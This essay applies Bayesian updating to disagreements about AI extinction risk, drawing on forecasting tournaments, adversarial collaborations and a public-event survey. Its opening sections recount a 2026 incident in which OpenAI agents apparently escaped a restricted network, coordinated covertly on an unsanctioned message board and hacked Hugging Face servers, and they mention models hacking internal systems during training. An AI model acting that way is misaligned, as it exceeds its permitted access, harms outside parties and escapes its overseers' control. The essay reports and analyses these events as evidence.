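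Commentators who were already concerned about AI saw in the incident the danger they had described for years. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, calling the incident a "wake-up call" because no human was directing the agents, nobody intended the attack, and it did real harm. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats it as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Professor Justin Cappos gives a general reason to expect similar incidents. He says that AI models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to, and that competition gives a company little incentive to impose safety controls on its own.

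Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, answers that such a test requires these systems to get around network restrictions and break into servers. He sees no surprising new ability and blames OpenAI's sloppiness. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also considers the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. He would prefer accounts that read like accident reports and do not describe the agents as giddy or self-sacrificing. A commentary in Lawfare criticizes OpenAI for presenting a failure of containment as proof of how capable its models are. OpenAI would benefit from that framing whether or not its models are dangerous, so the framing is much weaker evidence than the break-in.

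Some observers accept parts of both readings. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, a worried LessWrong post, blames both misaligned models and "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure". Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal", but he thought the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to reach real systems.

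A concerned person might say that an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by the middle of 2026 if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if not. The ratio of these is 3, which raises a credence of 20% to 43%. A skeptical person might keep the 60% but put the second figure at 40%, because careless testing would be fairly common even if AI never caused a catastrophe. The ratio is then 1.5, and the same credence rises to 27%. Both raise their credence, but they disagree about how often AI companies would make such mistakes if the technology turned out to be safe.

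The public reaction is separate evidence and may lower the estimate. Fortune asked whether the break-in would finally lead to regulation. Gravestein (2026) reports in *The Great Misalignment* that fifteen attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident. If a strong official response is 0.8 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not, the concerned person's estimate falls from 43% to 38%.

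Several later findings help in judging whether the break-in was an isolated case. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Two OpenAI researchers said, according to Gravestein's newsletter, that models had begun hacking the company's internal systems during training, with unsupervised activity as early as May. The Decoder reports that METR also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic reported some similar ones.

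These findings make it harder to defend the low ratio by arguing that one company set up one test badly. They don't establish the high ratio, because frequent misbehavior that people discover while the damage is still small could also precede a safe outcome.

A count of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of tests, because dozens of incidents could mean a high rate or a low one. Suppose companies run 500 comparable tests, and each has a 1% chance of a serious escape in the dangerous world and a 0.5% chance in the safe world. The chance of at least one escape is then 99% in the dangerous world and 92% in the safe one. The ratio of these chances is only 1.08, so learning that at least one escape has happened would raise a credence from 20% to 21%, even though each test is twice as likely to produce one in the dangerous world. The frequency of escapes would be much more informative.

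The break-in is also evidence in the dispute about values. If Astral Codex Ten's reading is right, the agents did something rather like flooding the room, which counts against Barnett's forecast. The incident does not yet show whether they misunderstood what their developers wanted or understood it and did something else. As Astral Codex Ten notes, OpenAI had not released the information that would show whether the model "knew" its actions were wrong.

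### Working backwards from a revised estimate

A person can also start from a change in their estimate and work out how strong the evidence for it would have to be. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum reported being a little less worried about AI than a couple of years earlier, perhaps going from 5% to 1%. In odds, that is a fall from 1:19 to 1:99. To justify it, the evidence as a whole would have to be about five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as it would be if one is.

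The contributor listed eleven considerations, of which five lower the risk, three raise it and three have an unclear effect. One of the five is that people have often expected the end of the world and been wrong. That is true, but the contributor presumably knew it when the estimate was 5%, so it cannot explain a later fall. Two others are based on AI revenue being spread across many companies. Governments can mediate between many firms more easily than they can restrain a single giant, and a firm with a smaller share of the revenue has less reason to pay for enormous training runs. Both effects follow from the same fact about the market, so they should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

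This leaves three fairly separate pieces of news: very capable AI seemed further off than before, revenue was more widely spread, and the public had come to dislike AI, which might help those who want to slow it down. If each is 1.5 times as probable without a catastrophe as with one, their combined ratio is 3.4, and the estimate falls from 5% to 1.5%. The contributor also saw more risk in the rivalry between the United States and China. A ratio of 1.3 in favour of catastrophe raises the estimate to 2%.

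To reach 1% despite that rivalry, each of the three would need a ratio of about 1.9, which seems high for public dislike. The stated reasons support a fall, but probably not one this large. The contributor had written the list in half an hour, described the numbers as a matter of "vibes" and asked for corrections. One commenter asked how the considerations added up to 1%.

A simpler explanation may be that the contributor came to think 5% had been too high from the start. Correcting old reasoning is a legitimate reason to lower an estimate without new evidence, but readers can judge the correction only if the contributor says that this is why the estimate changed.

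### Conservation of expected evidence

Bayes' rule also limits what a person can expect to believe later. Today's credence must equal the average of the credences the person might hold after seeing the evidence, with each weighted by its probability. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence.

Suppose researchers are about to search a new model for hidden aims. A person at 20% would go up to 30% if they found any, and gives that result a 40% chance. The credence after a clean search, *x*, has to satisfy:

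0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × *x* = 20%

A clean search should lower a credence of 20% to about 13%. Someone who plans to stay at 20% after a clean search has an average future credence of 24%, so their credence should already be 24%. If no clean search could lower the credence, finding a danger should not raise it either.

The same arithmetic applies to the break-in at Hugging Face. The concerned person gave it a 60% chance if the hypothesis was true and a 20% chance if it was false, which made 28% overall. If the middle of 2026 had passed without any such incident, their estimate should have fallen from 20% to 11%. Anyone who wouldn't have lowered their estimate in that case should distrust the rise to 43% after the break-in.

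The more someone expected a piece of evidence, the less it can raise their estimate. In Fortune, Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that safety researchers had been warning of models that choose actions their users do not intend. Anyone at 20% who had thought an incident like this 70% likely could rise to at most 29% when it happened, because a 70% chance of ending up at 29% already accounts for the whole 20%. The more confidently people predicted the break-in, the less it should have raised their estimates. It should have noticeably moved the estimate of a skeptic who says that nothing unusual happened but would have called such a break-in far-fetched a month earlier.

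Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. Under that rule, observations could raise his estimate of the risk but never lower it. A skeptic does the reverse by treating every well-behaved model as evidence of safety and every misbehaving one as a mere engineering fault.

### Alarm that a person can foresee

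Conservation of expected evidence requires only that the average expected change in a credence be zero. People sometimes take it to mean that nobody should be able to predict which way their credence will move, but Carlsmith shows in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that this is wrong. A voter who is 99% sure that a candidate has won, and who is about to open a newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming slightly more confident. The 1% chance of a fall to zero balances the likely small rise.

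Carlsmith's main example is about GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. Suppose a person gives an 80% chance to GPT-6 being "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The person's credence today has to be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Yet the same person, asked for a single number while the model is still years away, might say 10%. Or they might estimate the two cases separately, but without much feeling, as 20% and 10%, which gives 18%. Then GPT-6 arrives, as impressive as expected, and they jump to 50%. They had given this an 80% chance, so it was hardly surprising. The mistake was their earlier guess about what they would believe when they saw it.

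A bet shows why this is inconsistent. While the person still expects to be at 20%, they would agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, with the sale to take place only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 by then. When the day comes they value it at $50 and have to sell it for $30. (Carlsmith ignores the obvious difficulty of collecting.)

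He found the same fault in his own report, whose 5% estimate implied a risk of about 8% once the relevant systems exist. That meant being 92% sure that all would be well even when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He realized he would be much more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% had been too low. Someone who expects to be alarmed later, and thinks the alarm would be justified, should raise their estimate somewhat now.

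That condition leaves room for an objection, because fear of an impressive machine could be like fear of flying. People who are afraid of flying know that their estimate of the crash risk will shoot up on board, but they should not raise it beforehand. Carlsmith calls this a judgment call, but he generally trusts his future self more, because that self will have seen more. He applies the same principle to relief, so if he meets very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should not dismiss that reaction as a bias. People can also react too little to something they once feared, because it arrives in an ordinary week and they quickly get used to it.

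Conservation also limits how far anyone can expect to move. Nobody should think their credence has more than a 50% chance of ever doubling, or more than a 10% chance of rising tenfold. If a person at 20% had a 60% chance of later reaching 40%, their average future credence would be at least 24%, when it should equal their current 20%. Carlsmith applies the limit to a figure of one in five million from David Thorstad, a philosopher who is skeptical of AI risk. Someone with that credence should see at most a 0.01% chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Thorstad doubts that it makes sense to estimate the risk at all, so the limit may matter little to him. But it does apply to a skeptic who stays below 0.1% only because mainstream journals have not accepted the argument. If that skeptic sees a 10% chance that the journals will accept it, and would then move above 1%, their estimate should already be above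 0.1%.

Near-certainty of doom has the same problem. A person at 99.99% has to be at least 99% sure of never falling to 99%.

People should usually expect to move towards what they already think is true. A skeptic who thinks doom unlikely should expect to grow calmer over time, and should be suspicious of becoming steadily more worried. Carlsmith describes an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile downstream will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. The traveler will probably find no sign and raise the estimate to 10%, although death remains unlikely. Someone who expects powerful AI and thinks it will probably be safe, but doubts that anyone can confirm this in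 advance, is in a similar position. They can expect to become slightly more worried for a while. A jump from 8% to 50% on finding no sign would need some other explanation.

### Common errors

The public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face through news reports, blog posts, interviews and an outside investigation. A person who started at 20% and applied a likelihood ratio of 3 after each of three such accounts would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the estimate to 87%. Counting the event once would raise it to only 43%. Each further account should move the estimate only as far as its new information warrants.

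Separate incidents can also overlap as evidence. If OpenAI and Anthropic train their agents in similar ways, an escape at one company makes an escape at the other more probable in both the safe world and the dangerous one. The ratio for a new incident should therefore compare its probabilities in the two worlds given that the earlier incident happened. If that ratio is 1.3, the new incident raises the estimate from 43% to 49%. A second ratio of 3 would have raised it to 69%.

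People can change the meaning of a prediction once they know the result, often without noticing. One reviewer of Barnett's article easily remembered changing their mind as a teenager but struggled to think of major changes in their twenties and thirties, and suspected that people conveniently forget what they used to believe. Writing a forecast down in advance helps. Barnett offered to bet on whether AI systems would soon judge outcomes about as reliably as people do. Soares said that if developers trained the next models only on data up to 1990 and asked them what superintelligent machines should do, he did not expect them to propose the indirect approaches that alignment researchers have since devised. He thought this was only tangentially a test of the ability in dispute, but it would count against him if the models did propose those approaches.

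Good news is easy to overlook because it tends to be undramatic. Carlsmith gives examples of what a skeptic might expect to see, including better tools for examining a model's inner workings, better methods of supervising models that outperform people, and slow, well-coordinated progress. Suppose five such findings are independent and each has a ratio of 0.9. One alone would lower an estimate of 20% only to 18%, so a busy person may not bother to revise, but all five together would lower it to 13%. A skeptic who ignores five independent minor incidents, each with a ratio of 1.1, makes an error of the same size or larger, because together they would raise the estimate from 20% to 29%.

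The release of a better model often makes people more worried, even when nothing about it suggests that it is harder to control. Like Carlsmith's first premise, faster progress concerns only whether powerful AI will arrive, so by itself it can raise an estimate only by removing doubt about that. Someone who put the risk at 20% and the chance of powerful AI arriving at 80% could go no higher than 25% on such news, and would need a separate argument to go higher.

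## Testing the belief against people who disagree

Arguing with a well-informed opponent is a natural test of a credence, because people choose their own likelihood ratios and the opponent may spot mistakes they miss. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice organized long, careful exchanges between people who disagree about AI risk, and both times the two sides finished almost as far apart as they started.

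### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) deliberated in four stages. The organizers paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, and the institute is testing whether these two skills are early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster.

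Few participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Short-range forecasting skill does not explain the gap, since the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

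Several participants blamed the format when they discussed the announcement online. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject before it came. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%). Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before and had too little time to absorb them.

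### Eight weeks of argument

The institute took up these complaints in a smaller study in April and May 2023. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement and what would settle it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

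The organizers recruited eleven skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning. The organizers also recruited eleven concerned participants, whom they expected to put that chance above 10%. To find them, the organizers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject. Because the organizers looked for people who disagreed strongly and could argue well, the results may not apply to someone with a loosely held opinion.

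Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with a member of the other group. On these calls, participants had to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of the calls.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined more strictly than in most surveys. The definition covered only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI rules over billions of people would not count.

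| Probability of the catastrophe | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the debate probably caused little of this change. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were taking AI risk seriously. One of these three dropped from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them,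 and another changed a figure only to correct a typo.

The final medians, 0.12% and 20%, are further apart than a gap of about 20 percentage points may suggest. In odds, they are about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, so a skeptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 (832 ÷ 4) to move from the first to the second. The earlier example of the break-in at Hugging Face used a ratio of 3 for a concerned person. If a skeptic accepted that ratio, the break-in would raise a credence of 0.12% only to 0.36%, and reaching 20% would take about five independent events of the same strength.

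At the start, the ratio between the groups' median odds was 333, so the skeptics would have had to double their odds 8.4 times to match the other group. By the end, they would have had to double them 7.7 times. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% when measured in doublings.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have engaged with each other's arguments, they might expect different events by 2030, they might expect different events in the longer run, or they might see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.

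At the end, the organizers checked for misunderstanding by asking all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers matched well. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. Skeptics could explain that AI was advancing quickly, that alignment was an unsolved problem, and that competition might make developers careless. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that misunderstanding is not the main cause of the disagreement.

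A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned case left out a concerned participant's argument that survival, too, requires many things to go right. Soares made the same argument in reply to Carlsmith's chain of premises.

The skeptics worked more than twice as many hours as the concerned group and had extra reading that made the case for concern, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The study is therefore better evidence against the theory that skeptics have never engaged with the arguments than against the theory that concerned people have spent too little time with skeptics. Three of the eleven concerned participants and one skeptic were dissatisfied with the other group, and some people on both sides still felt misunderstood.

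### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median skeptic put the chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. They also gave similar probabilities that AI would lead to at least one of several terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, 30% for the skeptic and 40% for the concerned participant. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

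Part of this agreement comes from asking about a wider range of outcomes over a much longer time. The skeptics had not accepted the concerned group's forecast for this century. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics still gave a median of 1% and the concerned group 32%. So the strict definition of existential catastrophe explains only a little of the disagreement.

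Differences over timing explain more of the disagreement. The organizers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Most skeptics expected very capable AI this century but thought it would take centuries more to become dominant. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. The institute says it still needs to explain this gap between powerful AI and AI dominance.

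The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to danger. Someone testing a belief could ask an opponent about each of these separately. They might accept the skeptics' view that governments will react in time, for instance, but keep the concerned group's view of AI goals.

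The skeptics took the risk seriously even though their estimates were low. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

### Different starting points

Many disagreements in the study came from more general assumptions. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

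Readers of the institute's summary interpreted this differently. One asked whether concerned people trust long theoretical arguments on every subject or only on AI, in which case they might be making an exception for an idea they like. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because history contains no example of it. Someone replied that this might explain their reliance on theory but would not make long arguments about the future more reliable.

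How much to trust long theoretical arguments about AI is partly an empirical question. If people who trust such arguments also forecast other new technologies well, skeptics have a reason to take the arguments about AI more seriously. If their other forecasts are poor, people concerned about AI have a reason to lower their estimates of the risk. The institute would like to study whether trust in theoretical arguments is related to forecasting accuracy.

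### Cruxes and the value of information

The remaining explanation was that the groups expected different events by 2030. To investigate it, organizers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then asked for about an hour's work on each of four questions. For each one, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was yes. The organizers used these figures and each participant's overall estimate to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

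An event that would greatly change a person's mind is a poor test if it is almost certain not to happen. The median skeptic gave a 1.3% chance of existential catastrophe if AI caused two deadly accidents of increasing size by 2030, which is more than ten times the group's usual estimate. But the median skeptic gave such accidents only a 0.25% chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues call an event like this a red flag. For cruxes, they wanted questions whose answers would change a credence substantially on average, weighted by how likely each answer was.

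They measured this average with a quantity called the value of information. It starts from a standard measure of how uncertain someone is about a claim to which they give probability *p*:

uncertainty = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

A person's uncertainty about a belief is zero when the probability they assign to it, *p*, is 0% or 100%, and highest when *p* is 50%. The value of a question is the person's uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty they expect to have after learning the answer.

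Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will go up to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will go down to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, her uncertainty is 0.2173 now, 0.2575 after a yes and 0.1888 after a no. The value of the question is:

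0.2173 − (0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1888) = 0.0045

This is about 2% of 0.2173, the uncertainty Alice would lose if she learned for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. A yes would make her more uncertain by moving her closer to 50%, but the question is still worth asking because a no would make her less uncertain, and her uncertainty would fall on average across the two answers. Because the measure uses logarithms, it is sensitive to changes in small probabilities, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than a rise from 15% to 18%.

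At 2%, Alice's question would have ranked near the top of the concerned group's list. Rosenberg and colleagues looked at each individual's most valuable question, for which the median was about 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% among the skeptics. They know of no other study that has applied the measure to such a debate, so it is hard to tell whether these values are unusually low.

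Some familiar topics were useless as cruxes. The median person on each side would not have changed their view on learning whether American economic growth averaged at least 4% a year, whether the government required tests of AI systems before release, or whether AI became a more partisan issue. Sometimes the problem was the question's wording. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, but for the median person in each group, there was no value in asking whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it. One participant thought such a demonstration would be easy to produce, and another said the answer would depend entirely on who was judging.

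The two groups also wanted to know different things. Many of the concerned group's best questions were about alignment, such as whether researchers would find a solution that worked in principle. Skeptics were more interested in whether technologies capable of killing everyone would exist, and whether developers would have to disable an expensive AI system because it had sought power. A concerned person who explains the latest alignment research to a skeptic may therefore not be addressing what the skeptic wants to know.

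For each group, the most valuable question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would raise their estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate reached at least 5% by 2030. The median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, Christiano and Nanda, said their own estimates had halved. The same news would not change the median skeptic's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw a change of mind among trusted peers as a sign of surprising new evidence, though deference may also play a part.

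### The dangerous-capabilities crux

One question that mattered to both sides was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Skeptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would make them more concerned. Several more years without such a demonstration would reassure the concerned participants.

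The median skeptic put the chance of a yes at 1%, and expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 1% after a yes and 0.1% after a no. The median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 25% in the hour-long forecast, but had given 40% to a very similar question in ten minutes, so the figures are rough. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average narrow the disagreement between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Although this was the best question they found for bringing the sides together, it would close only about 5% of the gap.

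That figure is an average that includes the much smaller effect of a no. After a yes, the median concerned participant would be at 25%, so if the median skeptic rose from 0.1% to 1%, the gap would still be 24 percentage points. But the ratio between their odds would fall from 333 to 33. The skeptic would have changed their mind a great deal, because their odds would be about ten times higher.

There are several possible reasons why no question did better. Much can happen between 2030 and 2100, and the project may have missed the best questions. Someone at 0.1% also can't expect to move far, because of conservation of expected evidence. Participants may also have imagined different events when they considered a "yes" to the same question. Someone who already fears AI may picture a system that resists a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a laboratory test that meets the criteria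 only on a technicality. The organizers did not ask what participants would believe if several cruxes came true together, so we can't tell from their answers whether a series of surprises would bring the groups closer.

The answer in late 2026 depends on what counts as a demonstration. The break-in at Hugging Face came close in some respects, since OpenAI's agents left their restricted network and coordinated an attack for days. But to settle the question, an evaluator would have to conclude that models have all three abilities, and neither a successful break-in nor METR's account of how the agents cooperated is such a conclusion. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the study on LessWrong, a reader pointed out that one version of the criteria was much harder to meet than the others for models that run on specialized hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers.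 Two people using this crux should agree on a version before they look for an answer.

They do not have to wait until 2030 to revise their estimates. Suppose the events of 2026 persuade a skeptic that the chance of a yes is 20% instead of 1%, while the skeptic still expects to be at 1% after a yes and 0.1% after a no. The skeptic's credence should now be:

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%

This credence is almost three times what it was, even though the question remains open. Anyone who rejects this change needs to explain why a yes has not become more likely, or why that answer would no longer be so alarming.

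### An hour at Harvard

People changed their minds much more readily at the Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the survey answers that 89 of them gave before and after the event.

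The mean probability that the 89 people gave to extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 chose the same range as before. Changes depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
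| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One person had heard nothing about it. The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. An argument can be new evidence to someone who has never heard it, while someone who knows it well should already have taken it into account. This may also explain much of the contrast with the institute's study, where participants knew the subject and had firm views. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people and could easily be due to chance.

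It is hard to say how much of the rise the arguments caused. The study had no control group that heard a different talk or none. People had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. They chose from seven ranges, so a change of one range could represent anything from a small step to 20 percentage points. Soares also co-authored the study, which gave him an interest in the result.

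Kestin and Soares take the audience's increased confidence as further evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. Newcomers gained the most confidence, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. But people may become more confident after hearing one side explained well, whether or not it is right. A similar evening with a skeptical speaker would be a useful comparison. If newcomers there lowered their estimates by 10 points, that would suggest newcomers' estimates mostly reflect whom they happened to hear first.

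Conservation of expected evidence gives a newcomer some protection against persuasive speakers. A newcomer who knows in advance that a good speaker will raise their estimate of AI risk, whether or not the speaker is right, should not treat the rise as evidence about AI. A good argument should persuade them only to the extent that they would have expected a weaker one if the speaker were wrong.

### Scientific rivals and conspiracy theories

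Adversarial collaboration is older than the debate about AI, and scientists have used it mainly to settle disputes in psychology and economics. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponents had revised their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group had learned the conditions under which each side was right.

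Most of the scholars thought the collaboration had produced better work than their usual projects, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. But none said that the results favored their opponent's theory more than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not revised their views enough. The evidence is unlikely to have favored every respondent, although scholars whose theories did well may have been more willing to answer the survey. Everyone in the sample had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey missed people who had given up in anger. Tetlock helped run the institute's study and is a longtime supporter of the method.

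These scholars could design an experiment and see the result within months or years, yet only about a third of them clearly reported that anyone had revised their beliefs. People who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 have only indirect tests, so a small change in their beliefs after eight weeks is less surprising than it first appears.

Larger changes have come from conversations with language models. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief with evidence over two rounds of conversation. Confidence fell by 10 points on a 100-point scale for conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs. Whether participants thought they were talking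 to an AI or to an expert made no measurable difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the evidence itself was persuasive.

There are good reasons to doubt that the same method would correct a credence about AI risk. The researchers kept only beliefs that conflicted with expert consensus, so they knew which way each belief should move. Experts have no such consensus on AI risk, and a model instructed to lower someone's estimate could do so even if the estimate was already too low. Much of the evidence about future AI systems also doesn't exist yet, whereas the facts that would refute a false story about a past event often do. Some people may also reasonably distrust arguments about AI's dangers that come from an AI or the company that trained it.

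The fall in confidence may also overstate the effect of the conversations. Every participant talked with a model that argued against their belief, and the researchers excluded anyone who began below 50% confidence. When people are selected for high scores, their average often falls a little on a second measurement even if nothing happens in between. Still, the results are encouraging for factual questions within the larger dispute. If someone's estimate depends on a mistaken account of what happened in an experiment or at an AI company, clear evidence may correct the mistake fairly quickly.

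### A procedure for two people

Two people who disagree can make a first attempt at the most useful parts of these studies in an afternoon, rather than eight weeks. Each should choose an opponent who is curious and willing to learn, not necessarily the best-known defender of the other view. Scholars surveyed by Isch and colleagues also recommended involving a neutral third person whom both sides trust and keeping careful written records.

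1. Agree on the event and the deadline. Before discussing anything, each person writes down a credence and the main steps behind it.
2. Each person explains the other's view until the other accepts the explanation. They should include what has to go right for people to survive as well as what has to go wrong for them to die.
3. Compare the steps and find the one with the largest disagreement. Clear up any factual mistakes there first, using sources that both people accept.
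4. Each person suggests two or three cruxes that will have an answer within a few years. Both write down the probability of a yes and what their credence would be after a yes and after a no.
5. Check that these figures average out to each person's present credence. Drop any question that would move neither person, and reword any question whose answer could be a yes on a technicality.
6. Name someone to judge the answer and set a date for meeting again. If either person changes their credence today, they record whether an argument, a correction or recent news was the reason.

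To take an invented example, a good crux might be whether an independent evaluator will report by the end of 2028 that a leading model can avoid shutdown outside a laboratory.

| | Concerned person | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Credence now | 20% | 2% |
| Probability of a yes | 80% | 10% |
| Credence after a yes | 22% | 6.5% |
| Credence after a no | 12% | 1.5% |

The gap, now 18 percentage points, would fall to 15.5 after a yes and to 10.5 after a no. The question is useful because the two people expect different answers, and each would change their credence noticeably if the other's answer proved right.

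They can also calculate where each would end up on average if the other were right about the chance of a yes. The Forecasting Research Institute has been exploring this comparison under the name "counterpart credences". If the skeptic's 10% is correct, the concerned person should expect to end up at 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 12%, or 13%. If the concerned person's 80% is correct, the skeptic should expect to end up at 0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 1.5%, or 5.5%. They could then discuss why one expects a yes and the other doesn't.

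Sometimes they will find no such question, as often happened in the institute's study. They can then look for the more general assumption behind the disagreement, such as how far to trust long theoretical arguments, and forecast several unrelated questions on which it would lead them to different answers. These questions should resolve within a year or so. The results may show one person that a way of reasoning they rely on works less well than they thought, but will not settle how large the risk from AI is.

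## Deciding how much the agreement of one's own group counts

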